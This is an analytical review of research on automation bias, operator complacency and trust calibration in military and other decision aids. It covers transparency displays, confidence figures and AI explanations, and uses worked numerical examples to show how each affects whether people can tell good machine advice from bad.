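Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the evidence in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found complacency among both novices and experts. They concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Konaev and colleagues report that the more experienced of Mosier's pilots were less likely to detect failures, so experience may even have made them worse. That result is tentative because there were only 25 pilots.

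Experience seems to protect radiologists only partly against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Because all the readers saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment does not show how much those suggestions contributed to the later errors.

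Divided attention alone also doesn't easily explain the radiologists' results. They were looking at the images they had to judge and didn't have to steer an aircraft at the same time. Parasuraman and Manzey tie complacency to competing tasks, but Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing a problem and the automation's answer was hard to verify. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed the number of automation bias errors.

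A likely explanation is that checking can take attention from another job, as in the flight simulation, or require hard thinking, as when a radiologist has to work out a rating from scratch. Either demand gives people a reason to accept the answer on the screen. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing the mental load of decisions, but they also warn that few of the studies reported a statistical comparison with people working without automation.

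Operators with similar jobs also differ widely in how often they say they check. Bhana (2010), in *By the Book*, asked 276 US airline pilots how often they deliberately check the automation's mode after an event such as a runway change forces them to reprogram the flight computer. While 54 per cent said they did so at least 86 per cent of the time, about 14 per cent said no more than 45 per cent of the time. These are the pilots' own estimates, so the real rates may well be lower.

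### Fewer errors but worse discrimination

A more reliable aid can reduce the number of errors that get through while making its operator worse at catching the errors it makes. Suppose Aid A mislabels 10 tracks in 1,000 and its operator catches 70 per cent of those errors, so three get through. Aid B mislabels only 2 in 1,000, but its operator has stopped checking most labels and catches 20 per cent of the errors, so on average 1.6 get through.

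Any commander should prefer Aid B, which lets through about half as many errors. Even if its operator stopped checking altogether, only 2 would get through. But Aid B's operator accepts 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with 30 per cent for Aid A's operator. If appropriate trust includes distinguishing between cases, the operator of the safer system has the less appropriate trust. Aid B's reliability, rather than its operator's judgement, accounts for the lower number of errors.

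A smaller improvement in reliability could let more errors through. If an aid mislabels 4 tracks in 1,000 and its operator catches 20 per cent of the errors, 3.2 get through. That is slightly more than with Aid A, although the new aid makes fewer than half as many mistakes. In general, if operators catch 70 per cent of the old aid's errors, a replacement is certain to let fewer through only if it makes less than 30 per cent as many errors. Otherwise, the result depends on how far checking declines, which developers will not find out by testing the aid without an operator.

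After noticing an error, the operator also has to handle it correctly. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, has described an "automation conundrum": the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely the people overseeing it are to be aware of what is happening and able to take over when needed. Manual skills fade without use, and automation tends to fail in unusual conditions, where the operator needs more skill than normal. If the operator of Aid B notices 20 per cent of its errors but handles only half of those correctly, 1.8 errors go uncorrected instead of 1.6.

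The conundrum means that planners should not count on the operator, as a backup, to catch the same share of errors after every improvement to the automation. It doesn't show that armies should prefer worse automation, since Aid B still gives the better result in the example.

### When checking less is rational

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call operators complacent. An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, and will miss some failures even when dividing attention in the best possible way. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often the operator should have checked, and then show that the operator checked less often.

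A simple version of the calculation compares the cost of a check with the loss it can be expected to prevent. A check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the label is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the cost of a missed error, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose that a check reveals 80 per cent of errors and a missed error costs 200 times as much as a check. For Aid A the expected benefit is 0.01 × 0.8 × 200, or 1.6 times the cost, so the operator should check every label. For Aid B it is 0.32 times the cost, so the operator should check none. By this standard, an operator who still catches 20 per cent of Aid B's errors is checking too much.

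*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the same idea to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The researchers worked out the best way to divide attention, then compared it with data from earlier experiments. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so high reliability was no reason to look less often in that simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently, but they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what one would expect if growing complacency explained their poor monitoring.

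Skitka's students are harder to defend on these grounds, because they thought nearly one instruction in five was wrong and could check each one just by looking at another part of the screen. Skipping checks also did not measurably improve their performance on the joystick task. But they were taking part for course credit and mistakes had almost no consequences for them, so skipping checks may have been rational.

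Checking matters more in air defence, where an operator's mistakes can kill people. If a missed error is 100,000 times as bad as the effort of a check, the expected benefit of checking a label from Aid B is 160 times that effort. The operator should then check every label until the aid's error rate falls below one in 80,000. Nobody could learn from ordinary experience that an aid had become that reliable, because establishing it with 95 per cent confidence would take about 240,000 checked labels without an error, and an operator who has stopped checking collects no evidence.

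High stakes do not always favour checking, however, because the delay can be catastrophic too. If the track really is an incoming missile, spending ten seconds confirming the label may leave too little time to respond. Suppose that a fatal delay would be as bad as a fatal misidentification. The size of the loss then does not affect the decision, and checking a label from Aid B is worthwhile only if the chance that the delay proves fatal is below 0.002 × 0.8, or one in 625. An operator could therefore be right to check the label on a slow, distant track but accept it on a fast, nearby one.

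Moray and Inagaki are therefore right about how to define complacency, and their argument clears some operators of blame. But it does not show that reliability is enough for appropriate trust. An operator with excellent reasons never to check Aid B will still accept all its errors, including any that kill a friendly crew. A more reliable aid makes fewer errors, but it also gives the operator less reason to look for those that remain. Operators have more reason to look when checks are easier. In the formula, if a check takes a tenth of the effort, it remains worthwhile for errors that are ten times as rare.

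## Displays that show a system's plans, reasoning and confidence

A display that makes checks easier might help operators tell the machine's correct outputs from its mistakes, even if it makes as many mistakes as before. An air-defence operator who sees only the word "hostile" has to look up the track's speed, altitude and route to check the label. If the screen also shows that the machine labelled the aircraft hostile because its transponder was silent, an operator who knows of a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder can spot the mistake at once.

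### Three levels of information on one screen

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, sets out the model that most military research on such displays has followed. An "agent" here is software or a robot that plans and acts with some independence. The model draws on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and predict what will happen next.

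Suppose an operator supervises several unmanned vehicles, and the planning software proposes sending one to search a harbour. Chen and colleagues collected design ideas that could guide what the screen shows.

| Level | What the operator learns | What the screen shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The software's goals and proposed actions, and the state of the vehicles | A dashed line for the proposed route, which turns solid when the operator approves it, and gauges for fuel, speed and altitude |
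| 2 | The reasoning behind the plan and the limits on it | Larger icons for vehicles that can arrive sooner, fainter icons for those with unsuitable equipment, and coloured blocks for the fuel the plan would use |
| 3 | The projected results and how uncertain they are | A timeline for each vehicle, a margin around the route that widens with uncertainty, and a red mark beside an out-of-date weather report |

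With only level 1, the operator might wonder why the software passed over the nearest drone. Level 2 shows that that drone has the wrong sensors. Level 3 adds that the plan may take longer than expected because the weather report is old. An operator in a hurry may not need all this, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and its likely outcome could be enough.

They also state that they do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because a display may reveal that a system is unreliable.

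### Choosing between plans

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, the software recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of every eight missions, outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent, made its recommendation wrong. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed only the plan. Another added the reasons for it, in text and in a wheel-shaped chart of factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest also marked what the software was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

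*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, gives the rates at which participants accepted and rejected the advice.

| Display | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

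(The rates for the plan-only display follow from the differences that Bhaskara reports, and the last column from the mix of five correct recommendations to three wrong ones.)

Accepting every recommendation would have produced 62.5 per cent correct choices. With the displays, participants accepted good advice and rejected bad advice more often, so the displays helped them tell good advice from bad rather than just making them more willing to follow it. Reasons helped most with accepting good advice, while uncertainty information mainly helped with rejecting bad advice. Participants took no longer to decide and reported no more workload.

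The experiment's conditions favored transparency because participants had information that the software had not taken into account. Someone who knows that the commander wants a quiet search can see the mistake in a plan whose stated reason is speed. An operator with no independent information would have nothing to compare with the displayed reasons. The software was also wrong far more often than most armies would tolerate, which gave participants good reason to keep checking it.

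Stowers and others repeated the experiment with a display that separated projected results from uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), an overview by the model's developers, reports that performance was again best when the display showed everything, but that people took longer to decide. People also may not enjoy using the display that helps them most. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated an interface based on the same model, found that performance improved when the screen showed uncertainty, although usability appeared to fall.

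Visible reasoning could also let operators correct a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it. In the developers' example, software plans around three constraints, but the operator knows that one no longer matters. If the screen lists the constraints, the operator can tell the software to ignore that one.

### When more reasoning stopped helping

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that an extra piece of information could undo the benefit of showing reasons. In the first experiment, 60 people guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city while watching for hostile targets and answering questions from headquarters. Over three missions, software called RoboLeader proposed 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Participants could catch the errors by using a commander's messages about activity on their original route, but they knew nothing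 about conditions on the proposed alternative.

One group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour. According to Bhaskara, people who saw the reason without the report's age accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than either of the other groups. People who also saw the report's age accepted about as many as those who saw no reason, and the difference was not significant. None of the displays changed how often people rejected correct recommendations.

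The experiment shows that a true and relevant fact can make decisions worse if operators don't know what to do with it. It doesn't quite establish that people can have too much transparency. Wright and colleagues describe the age of the report as ambiguous. Fog may or may not clear in an hour, and participants had no rule for deciding when a report was too old to use. A clearer message, such as "this report is probably out of date", might have helped.

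The group that made the fewest wrong acceptances also trusted RoboLeader least on average, although the differences in trust were slight. A designer who chose among the three displays by trust ratings would therefore have rejected the one that led to the fewest wrong acceptances.

In a second experiment, participants could see possible hazards on both routes. Showing RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect on how often they accepted wrong advice, and differences between individuals mattered more. This may be because reasons help partly by supplying facts, and these participants already had many of those facts on their map. In both experiments, the simulation paused while participants made their choice, but a real convoy under threat could not pause.

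Another series of experiments used the "autonomous squad member", a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot. Selkowitz and others had participants watch for threats while monitoring the robot through four versions of its display. Participants understood the robot's reasoning better, predicted its next state better and trusted it more when the display included projected results as well as current actions and reasons. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further gain, and workload did not differ between displays. Participants had no advice to accept or reject, so these results provide little evidence about reliance.

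In later work on the same robot, Julia Wright and others found that transparency did not offset the effect of the robot's errors on trust. Some loss of trust after an error is appropriate, so this need not count against the display. But it suggests that designers cannot rely on a good display to restore trust in a system that keeps making mistakes.

### How consistent the benefits are

The model's developers, Chen, Barnes and colleagues, wrote in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) that performance "consistently" improved as agents became more transparent. In the same year, Bhaskara reviewed five studies, at least four of which had Chen as an author, and found less consistent results.

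Showing reasons generally improved performance, but adding more information did not reliably improve it further. Workload did not change in any of the three studies that measured it. Decision times did not change in two studies and were longer in one experiment in a third study. Trust did not change consistently. It rose with uncertainty information in Mercado's experiment and with projected results in the squad member experiment, but barely changed in the convoy experiment.

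Later reviews are more favourable. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites reviews from 2020, 2022 and 2023 which indicate that transparency can accompany more accurate use of automation without adding time or workload. It also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others in which greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and worse at telling right advice from wrong overall.

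Their own experiment helps explain how the results can differ. They asked 131 students to choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from software that was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the software gave to speed, fuel and risk of discovery. For the other half, it also showed the software's calculations and which vehicle it rated better on each count.

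With the fuller display, participants accepted 91 per cent of correct recommendations, compared with 86 per cent with the simpler one. They rejected wrong recommendations about equally often with both displays (73 and 72 per cent). Over 100 missions, 25 of them with wrong recommendations, the fuller display would lead to about four more correct choices, nearly all from accepting good advice. Participants would still follow about seven of the wrong recommendations. With the fuller display, they also decided about a second faster, reported less workload and trusted the software more.

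So the fuller display mostly reduced underreliance, whereas Mercado's displays also reduced overreliance. The kind of error may explain the difference. Mercado's participants could compare the software's reasons with what the commander wanted, while Tatasciore's had to notice that a symbol was missing from a bar chart or that the software had added the wrong number. People can quickly confirm good advice from a chart full of calculations, but they may not study it closely enough to find a mistake.

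In practice missions without advice, the students had chosen correctly about 83 per cent of the time. I estimate from the reported rates that, with advice, they chose correctly about 82 or 83 per cent of the time using the simpler display and 86 or 87 per cent using the fuller one. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first, but it suggests that the advice helped little unless people could see what it was based on.

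### Showing confidence for each case

Displays of a system's goals, reasons and projections leave the operator to work out whether its advice is right. A confidence figure estimates this for each case, so it is the display most directly aimed at helping the operator discriminate between right and wrong advice. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, give the example of a car that has learned mostly from motorway driving and performs worse in cities. The driver needs to know both the car's overall record and how far to trust it on the current street.

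The aircraft example shows how much such a figure could add. The aid labels 90 of 100 aircraft correctly, and the operator alone would label 80 correctly. Suppose the aid marks 20 of its labels as low-confidence, and these include eight of its ten errors. It is then right on 78 of the 80 high-confidence labels but only 12 of the other 20. An operator who accepts the 80 and judges the 20 unaided gets 78 + 16, or 94, right, without needing to understand how the aid works. This is halfway from 90 to the maximum of 98, which the operator would reach by judging all 20 correctly.

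The gain depends on the operator doing well on the cases that are hard for the aid. If the aid's confidence is low because the radar returns are poor, the operator may struggle with them too. An operator who gets only 12 of those 20 aircraft right ends up back at 90.

McGuirl and Sarter tested this kind of display in 2006 with pilots dealing with ice forming in flight. As Tatasciore and colleagues describe the study, some pilots saw a constantly updated graph of the decision aid's confidence, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those with the graph were less prone to automation bias. However, a common strategy was to reject all low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct. If there are two options and low-confidence advice is right six times in ten, a pilot who always does the opposite will be right only four times in ten.

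Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from confidence information. About half their participants saw whether the software was "highly" confident (right 90 per cent of the time) or "somewhat" confident (right 60 per cent of the time). These participants used the information to adjust how readily they agreed with the software, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad. When confidence was high, they accepted more of the correct advice (91 per cent, against 87) but rejected less of the wrong advice (64 per cent, against 74).

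People with confidence information and the simpler display made about 83 correct choices in 100 missions. They could have done better by accepting all the high-confidence advice and deciding the other missions unaided. The high-confidence advice would have given them 45 correct choices out of 50. Deciding the other 50 missions at the 83 per cent accuracy they managed in practice would have added about 41 or 42, for a total of 86 or 87. The confidence information could therefore have improved their results, but they did not use it well enough to get that benefit.

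Other results are just as mixed. Alarms that distinguish "potentially too high" from "too high" have helped people decide when to respond. But when Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether a picture contained more blue or orange dots, seeing an aid's confidence did not help them use the aid better, whether it was shown as a rating, odds or a percentage.

The way a display expresses confidence may matter in some tasks. Chen and colleagues advise designers to consider ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities, and to train operators to interpret extreme values. A rise from 95 to 99 per cent, for example, looks small, but the advice is then wrong one time in 100 instead of five. They also recommend that military displays show the chance of success instead of the chance of failure, because people tend to take greater risks when trying to avoid a loss.

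### When the confidence figure is wrong

A confidence display can also leave operators worse off than no display. Suppose the operator in the aircraft example trusts the figures and acts sensibly on them, accepting a label when the displayed confidence is above 80 per cent and otherwise judging the aircraft unaided.

| What the display does | What the operator does | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
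| Shows no confidence figure | Accepts every label | 90 |
| Marks 20 labels as 60% likely to be right, including eight of the ten errors | Judges those 20 unaided | 94 |
| Marks the same 20 labels as 90% likely to be right | Accepts every label | 90 |
| Marks 20 labels at random as 60% likely to be right | Judges those 20 unaided | 88 |
| Marks 20 labels as 60% likely to be right, none of them errors | Judges those 20 unaided | 86 |

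Inflated confidence figures make the display useless, because the operator no longer sees any reason to step in. Figures unrelated to the errors do harm, because they lead the operator to recheck correct labels and trust wrong ones. The aid's accuracy is 90 per cent in every row. A machine can do its task well but misjudge its own performance, so developers need to test both its accuracy and its confidence figures.

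This problem arises in practice with neural networks that classify images. Such a network gives each possible label a score that looks like a probability, then chooses the label with the highest one. Designers often display that score as the network's confidence, but it need not match how often the label is right. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network to predict whether the first had chosen correctly.

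They then compared the two kinds of confidence in a system that asked for help when it was unsure. Sixteen people viewed 50 pictures with each of two image classifiers, both 80 per cent accurate, and had five seconds to decide whether to label a picture themselves. One classifier used its ordinary score to decide when to ask for help, and the other used the trained self-assessment. The system also adjusted to each person. For the first eight, it asked for help less readily after they ignored a request and more readily after they stepped in without one. For the other eight, it used a model that predicted each person's trust and whether they were likely to help.

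In the first round, participants let through an average of 2.37 of the ten errors when the classifier used trained self-assessment, compared with 4.75 when it used the ordinary score. They also made fewer needless takeovers, 4.1 instead of 9.37. Overreliance and underreliance both fell, and the combined accuracy of person and machine rose from 90 to 95 per cent. Trust rose by about 34 per cent. The second round gave similar results, with trust rising by about 52 per cent. An earlier study by Ingram and others, which displayed the ordinary score, found no increase in trust.

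The experiment is good evidence that the quality of the confidence estimate matters, but the test conditions were very favourable. The pictures showed clear, single objects such as cats and ships. Almost all the team's errors were classifier errors that nobody corrected, so participants must have made very few mistakes when they stepped in. They could probably have labelled nearly every picture correctly without the classifier. An air-defence operator cannot be that sure of the right answer. All the participants were also engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, the company that developed the system and has applied for a patent on it. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in novel situations, where operators need it most.

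### Cues that prompt recalibration

A confidence figure that is always on the screen competes for attention with everything else there. Okamura and Yamada therefore proposed showing a cue only when the operator's trust is wrong enough to lead to a bad choice. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a conference presentation, gives their rule in terms of three probabilities:

Overtrust: P<sub>trust</sub> > P<sub>man</sub> > P<sub>auto</sub>

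Undertrust: P<sub>trust</sub> < P<sub>man</sub> < P<sub>auto</sub>

P<sub>auto</sub> is the chance that the machine will succeed, P<sub>trust</sub> is the operator's estimate of that chance, and P<sub>man</sub> is the chance that the operator would succeed alone. Suppose jamming has reduced an identification aid to 60 per cent accuracy, the operator still believes it is 90 per cent accurate, and the operator alone would be right 80 per cent of the time. This is overtrust, because the operator believes the aid is more accurate than they are when it is less accurate, so the system displays a cue. If the aid is 95 per cent accurate and the operator believes it is 85 per cent accurate, no cue appears, because the operator is already right to rely on it.

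Okamura and Yamada tried four kinds of cue, and people who received any of them calibrated their trust better than people who received none. The three probabilities are hard to estimate during real work. Operators can't stop to rate their trust, so the system has to infer it from behaviour, such as how often they take control, or from measures such as heart rate and eye movements.

Taylor describes a headset display for pilots whose aircraft fights under automatic control while they attend to other tasks. It showed whether the aircraft was in an offensive, neutral or defensive position, its chance of winning within 30 seconds, and a warning of sharp manoeuvres. Pilots found the position indicator useful, though some wanted it only when the aircraft was on the defensive. The software revised its assessments several times a second, so the designers had to slow the display to a speed people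 could follow.

The chance of winning proved hard to calculate, and Taylor concluded that the estimate has to be reliable to be useful. The system must also use this estimate as P<sub>auto</sub> when it determines whether the pilot needs a cue. If the estimate is too high, the system will miss cases of overtrust and may even prompt a doubtful pilot to leave the automation in control.

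## Explanations of individual recommendations

An operator can learn from a confidence figure that a label may be wrong, but not where the mistake might be. An explanation of the label can narrow down where to look. If the screen shows that the software classed an aircraft as hostile because it was descending towards a ship, the operator can check this against the altitude reading.

### Evidence and reassurance

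Explanations can affect reliance by giving the operator something to check. If the explanation for a label is that the aircraft is descending, the operator has a reason to reject the label if the aircraft is actually climbing, and more reason to accept it if the aircraft is descending. Checking explanations in this way helps the operator tell right labels from wrong ones.

A specific, well-worded explanation can also make the software seem competent, so the operator may accept the label without looking at the altitude. The operator then relies on the label more, whether it is right or wrong. The effect of an explanation therefore depends on whether the operator uses it to check the label.

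A check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, and an explanation can either encourage or discourage checking. An explanation that points to the altitude reading makes the check quicker, which lowers c, and may make it more likely to reveal an error, which raises d. Both changes favour checking. An explanation that merely impresses the operator lowers their estimate of p, the chance that the label is wrong. If that estimate is low enough, a check seems pointless.

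Overall accuracy does not show which effect is occurring. Suppose the operator, working alone, would identify 80 of 100 aircraft correctly, with errors independent of the aid's. The aid identifies 90 correctly in normal conditions and 60 during jamming. Without explanations, the operator follows the aid in half of the cases where exactly one of them is right.

| Effect of the explanation | Sides with the aid when only the aid is right | Sides with the aid when only the operator is right | Correct with the 90% aid | Correct with the 60% aid |
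|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 50% | 85 | 70 |
| Reassures the operator | 80% | 80% | 88 | 64 |
| Gives the operator something to check | 80% | 20% | 93 | 83 |

With the better aid, reassurance alone raises the score from 85 to 88, even though the operator accepts 80 per cent of the errors they could have corrected, up from 50. During jamming, the same reassurance reduces correct identifications by six. An experiment with a good aid can therefore make explanations look useful when they have only made people agree with the aid more often.

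### The camouflaged-soldier experiments

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments that provide an early military example of unearned reassurance. Students at Cameron University used an automated aid to decide whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, contained a camouflaged soldier. They considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted it, even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve their trust.

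This explanation concerned the aid's errors in general, but it could still have helped with particular slides. If the students had learned that the aid sometimes mistook bushes for soldiers, they could have looked for a bush wherever it reported a soldier, and would have relied on it more only on the slides where it was right. Instead, knowing the cause of the errors seems to have made them less alarming. The explanation helped when the aid was good, because it stopped people from abandoning it over a few mistakes, but it encouraged misuse when the aid was poor.

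### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research arm, later made explanation a research goal in its own right. It planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective written partly by the programme's managers. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), the concern was that systems able to learn and act on their own would be less effective if they could not explain their decisions to their users.

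DARPA's explainable AI programme aimed for appropriate trust, not simply more trust. Gunning and Aha describe three lines of work in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*: methods for learning more explainable models, interfaces for presenting explanations, and research on the psychology of explanation. Teams of developers worked on the models and interfaces. Gunning (2017) lists questions a user might ask a machine in the briefing slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?"

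The reasons for one label may explain why the software chose it without showing an operator when the software fails. To judge that, the operator needs its record in similar cases. An operator who has heard a good explanation may feel that they also know whether to trust the software.

Critics now doubt that the research delivered what users needed. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites Hoffman's analysis of 34 self-explaining systems published between 2019 and 2021. Hoffman sorted their explanations into seven types, from the simplest, which pointed to surface features of the input, to the most demanding, which let users interact with the system and adapt it. The most demanding type improved users' understanding most, but designers used it least. The analysis covers the whole field and doesn't directly evaluate DARPA's projects, and the paper citing it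 argues for a different research agenda. Still, the analysis suggests that developers mostly built the kinds of explanation that were easiest to produce.

### More agreement, but no better judgement

In the law school experiment that Guo and colleagues later reanalysed, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct. This was a further reason for doubt, because an explanation that worked as evidence should have made people less likely to accept wrong advice.

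*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. It also cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations may still have helped on some tasks and misled people on others, which could average out to no effect.

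Mishra and colleagues' own experiment shows how an explanation can raise accuracy without improving judgement. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying or assessing used cars whether the asking prices in real listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right on 75 per cent of them. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and the model's overall verdict. Some participants also saw a written explanation. Others also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. A final group saw all three verdicts with an explanation of each.

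| What participants saw | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts with explanations | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

(The rates for following advice come from the shares of each outcome that Mishra and colleagues report.)

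Explanations added 2.1 percentage points to accuracy when participants saw only the overall verdict and 3.8 points when they also saw the separate verdicts. Accuracy here is the share of decisions that were correct, although Mishra and colleagues call it "appropriate reliance". The gap between how often participants followed correct advice and how often they followed wrong advice was about 12 points with both the least and the most detailed displays. Accuracy rose because participants agreed more often with a model that was usually right.

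Participants would have scored 75 per cent, well above the best group, if they had accepted every verdict from the model. Instead, they overrode it on 30.5 per cent of listings, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. The explanations were therefore useful because they reduced underreliance.

The experiment does not rule out that explanations helped people slightly in telling the model's good advice from its bad advice. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the listings, so changes in how people handled its errors are hard to detect. The overall gain from explanations was only just significant, on a one-sided test that checked for improvement but not for harm. But if explanations had made these car buyers good at judging the model's advice, the results in the table would be very different.

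The separate verdicts were an even clearer case of reassurance. When the model reached the same conclusion from the photographs and the specifications, showing people this raised the rate at which they followed correct advice from 71 to 80 per cent, but it also cut the rate at which they rejected wrong advice from 37.5 to 25 per cent. People took the agreement as confirmation, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the model was right equally often whether or not its two verdicts agreed. Both verdicts came from the same model, which can easily make the same mistake in both.

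Showing participants that the verdicts disagreed changed almost nothing. Disagreement might well be a sign of error in a working system, but these participants never found out which of their decisions were right, so they could not learn what it meant. An operator who sees that radar and infrared sensors support different labels would similarly need to know how often the aid is wrong when the sensors disagree.

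### Whether people read the explanation

An explanation can't serve as evidence if nobody reads it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, set out to compare several forms of explanation and found that many participants had barely looked at them. The 283 participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They made each prediction alone, saw a suggestion from an AI that was right about 73 per cent of the time, and then made a final choice. One group got no explanation. For the others, coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text showed which facts about the student, such as grades or debts, had most influenced the AI's suggestion.

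In the later part of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87 per cent missed it. This exaggerates how little people read, because the instruction appeared in the easiest case of the set, where the AI agreed with what every participant had already chosen. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it did not.

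Reading the explanation only after a disagreement saves time and usually does no harm, but it doesn't help when the operator and the aid make the same mistake. If both take a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the aid's label matches the operator's opinion, so the operator has no reason to read the explanation. It might have contained a detail that would have changed their mind.

People who disagreed with the AI did respond to explanations, some of them indiscriminately. Participants with no experience of AI who received the text explanation switched to the AI's answer in 76.7 per cent of cases when it was right and 73.3 per cent when it was wrong. On Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios, that is a RAIR of about 0.77 and an RSR of about 0.27. These add up to 1.03, and someone who could not tell good advice from bad would score 1. Participants with experience of AI switched in 51.1 and 36.9 per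 cent of cases respectively, for a total of 1.14. They were somewhat better at telling good advice from bad but rejected about half of the good advice.

These figures come from small subgroups that Spillner and colleagues compared without a formal test. They also tested text and bar charts in a later round than highlighting and no explanation, and with a different AI, so the format may not account for all of the difference. Still, the novices' results are what one would expect if a paragraph of reasons worked mainly as a sign of competence.

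### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they expect to gain, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes a wrong answer much easier to detect. Their participants worked on mazes with an AI's help. Finding a way through a hard maze is slow, but following a route already drawn takes a few seconds, and a route that runs into a wall is plainly wrong. Fok and Weld (2024) likewise argued that explanations are useful to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

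Mishra and colleagues think this is why their explanations failed to improve judgement. The text described how the model had weighed the photographs and specifications, but it told participants nothing new about the car and gave them no quick way to check whether the weighing was sound. An air-defence operator would face the same problem if an aid classified an aircraft as hostile because its radar return resembled a bomber's. Unless the operator could read radar returns, the explanation could reassure them but would not help them judge whether the aid was right.

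*Show me the evidence* describes a fact-checking experiment that put the evidence on the same screen as the explanation. Its 208 participants each assessed eight claims with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them, and decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. All could open two source documents with a click. One group also read an explanation of the AI's verdict, another read why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest got only the verdict and a certainty figure from the AI.

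| What participants saw besides the documents | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and certainty figure only | 73% | 36% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71% | 32% |

People in every group told right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Participants cited the documents as a basis for 68 per cent of their decisions, more than anything else, and the explanations for 52 per cent. Every group had the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped people judge the verdicts. Participants could also avoid a doubtful verdict by asking for more research without penalty, an option that an operator facing an incoming aircraft may not have.

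Explanations led people to look at less evidence. In the group without them, 83 per cent of participants opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with them. An accurate summary can save time, and some participants said the explanations helped them spot errors in the AI's logic. But a person who reads a summary instead of the source is relying on the AI to report the source accurately.

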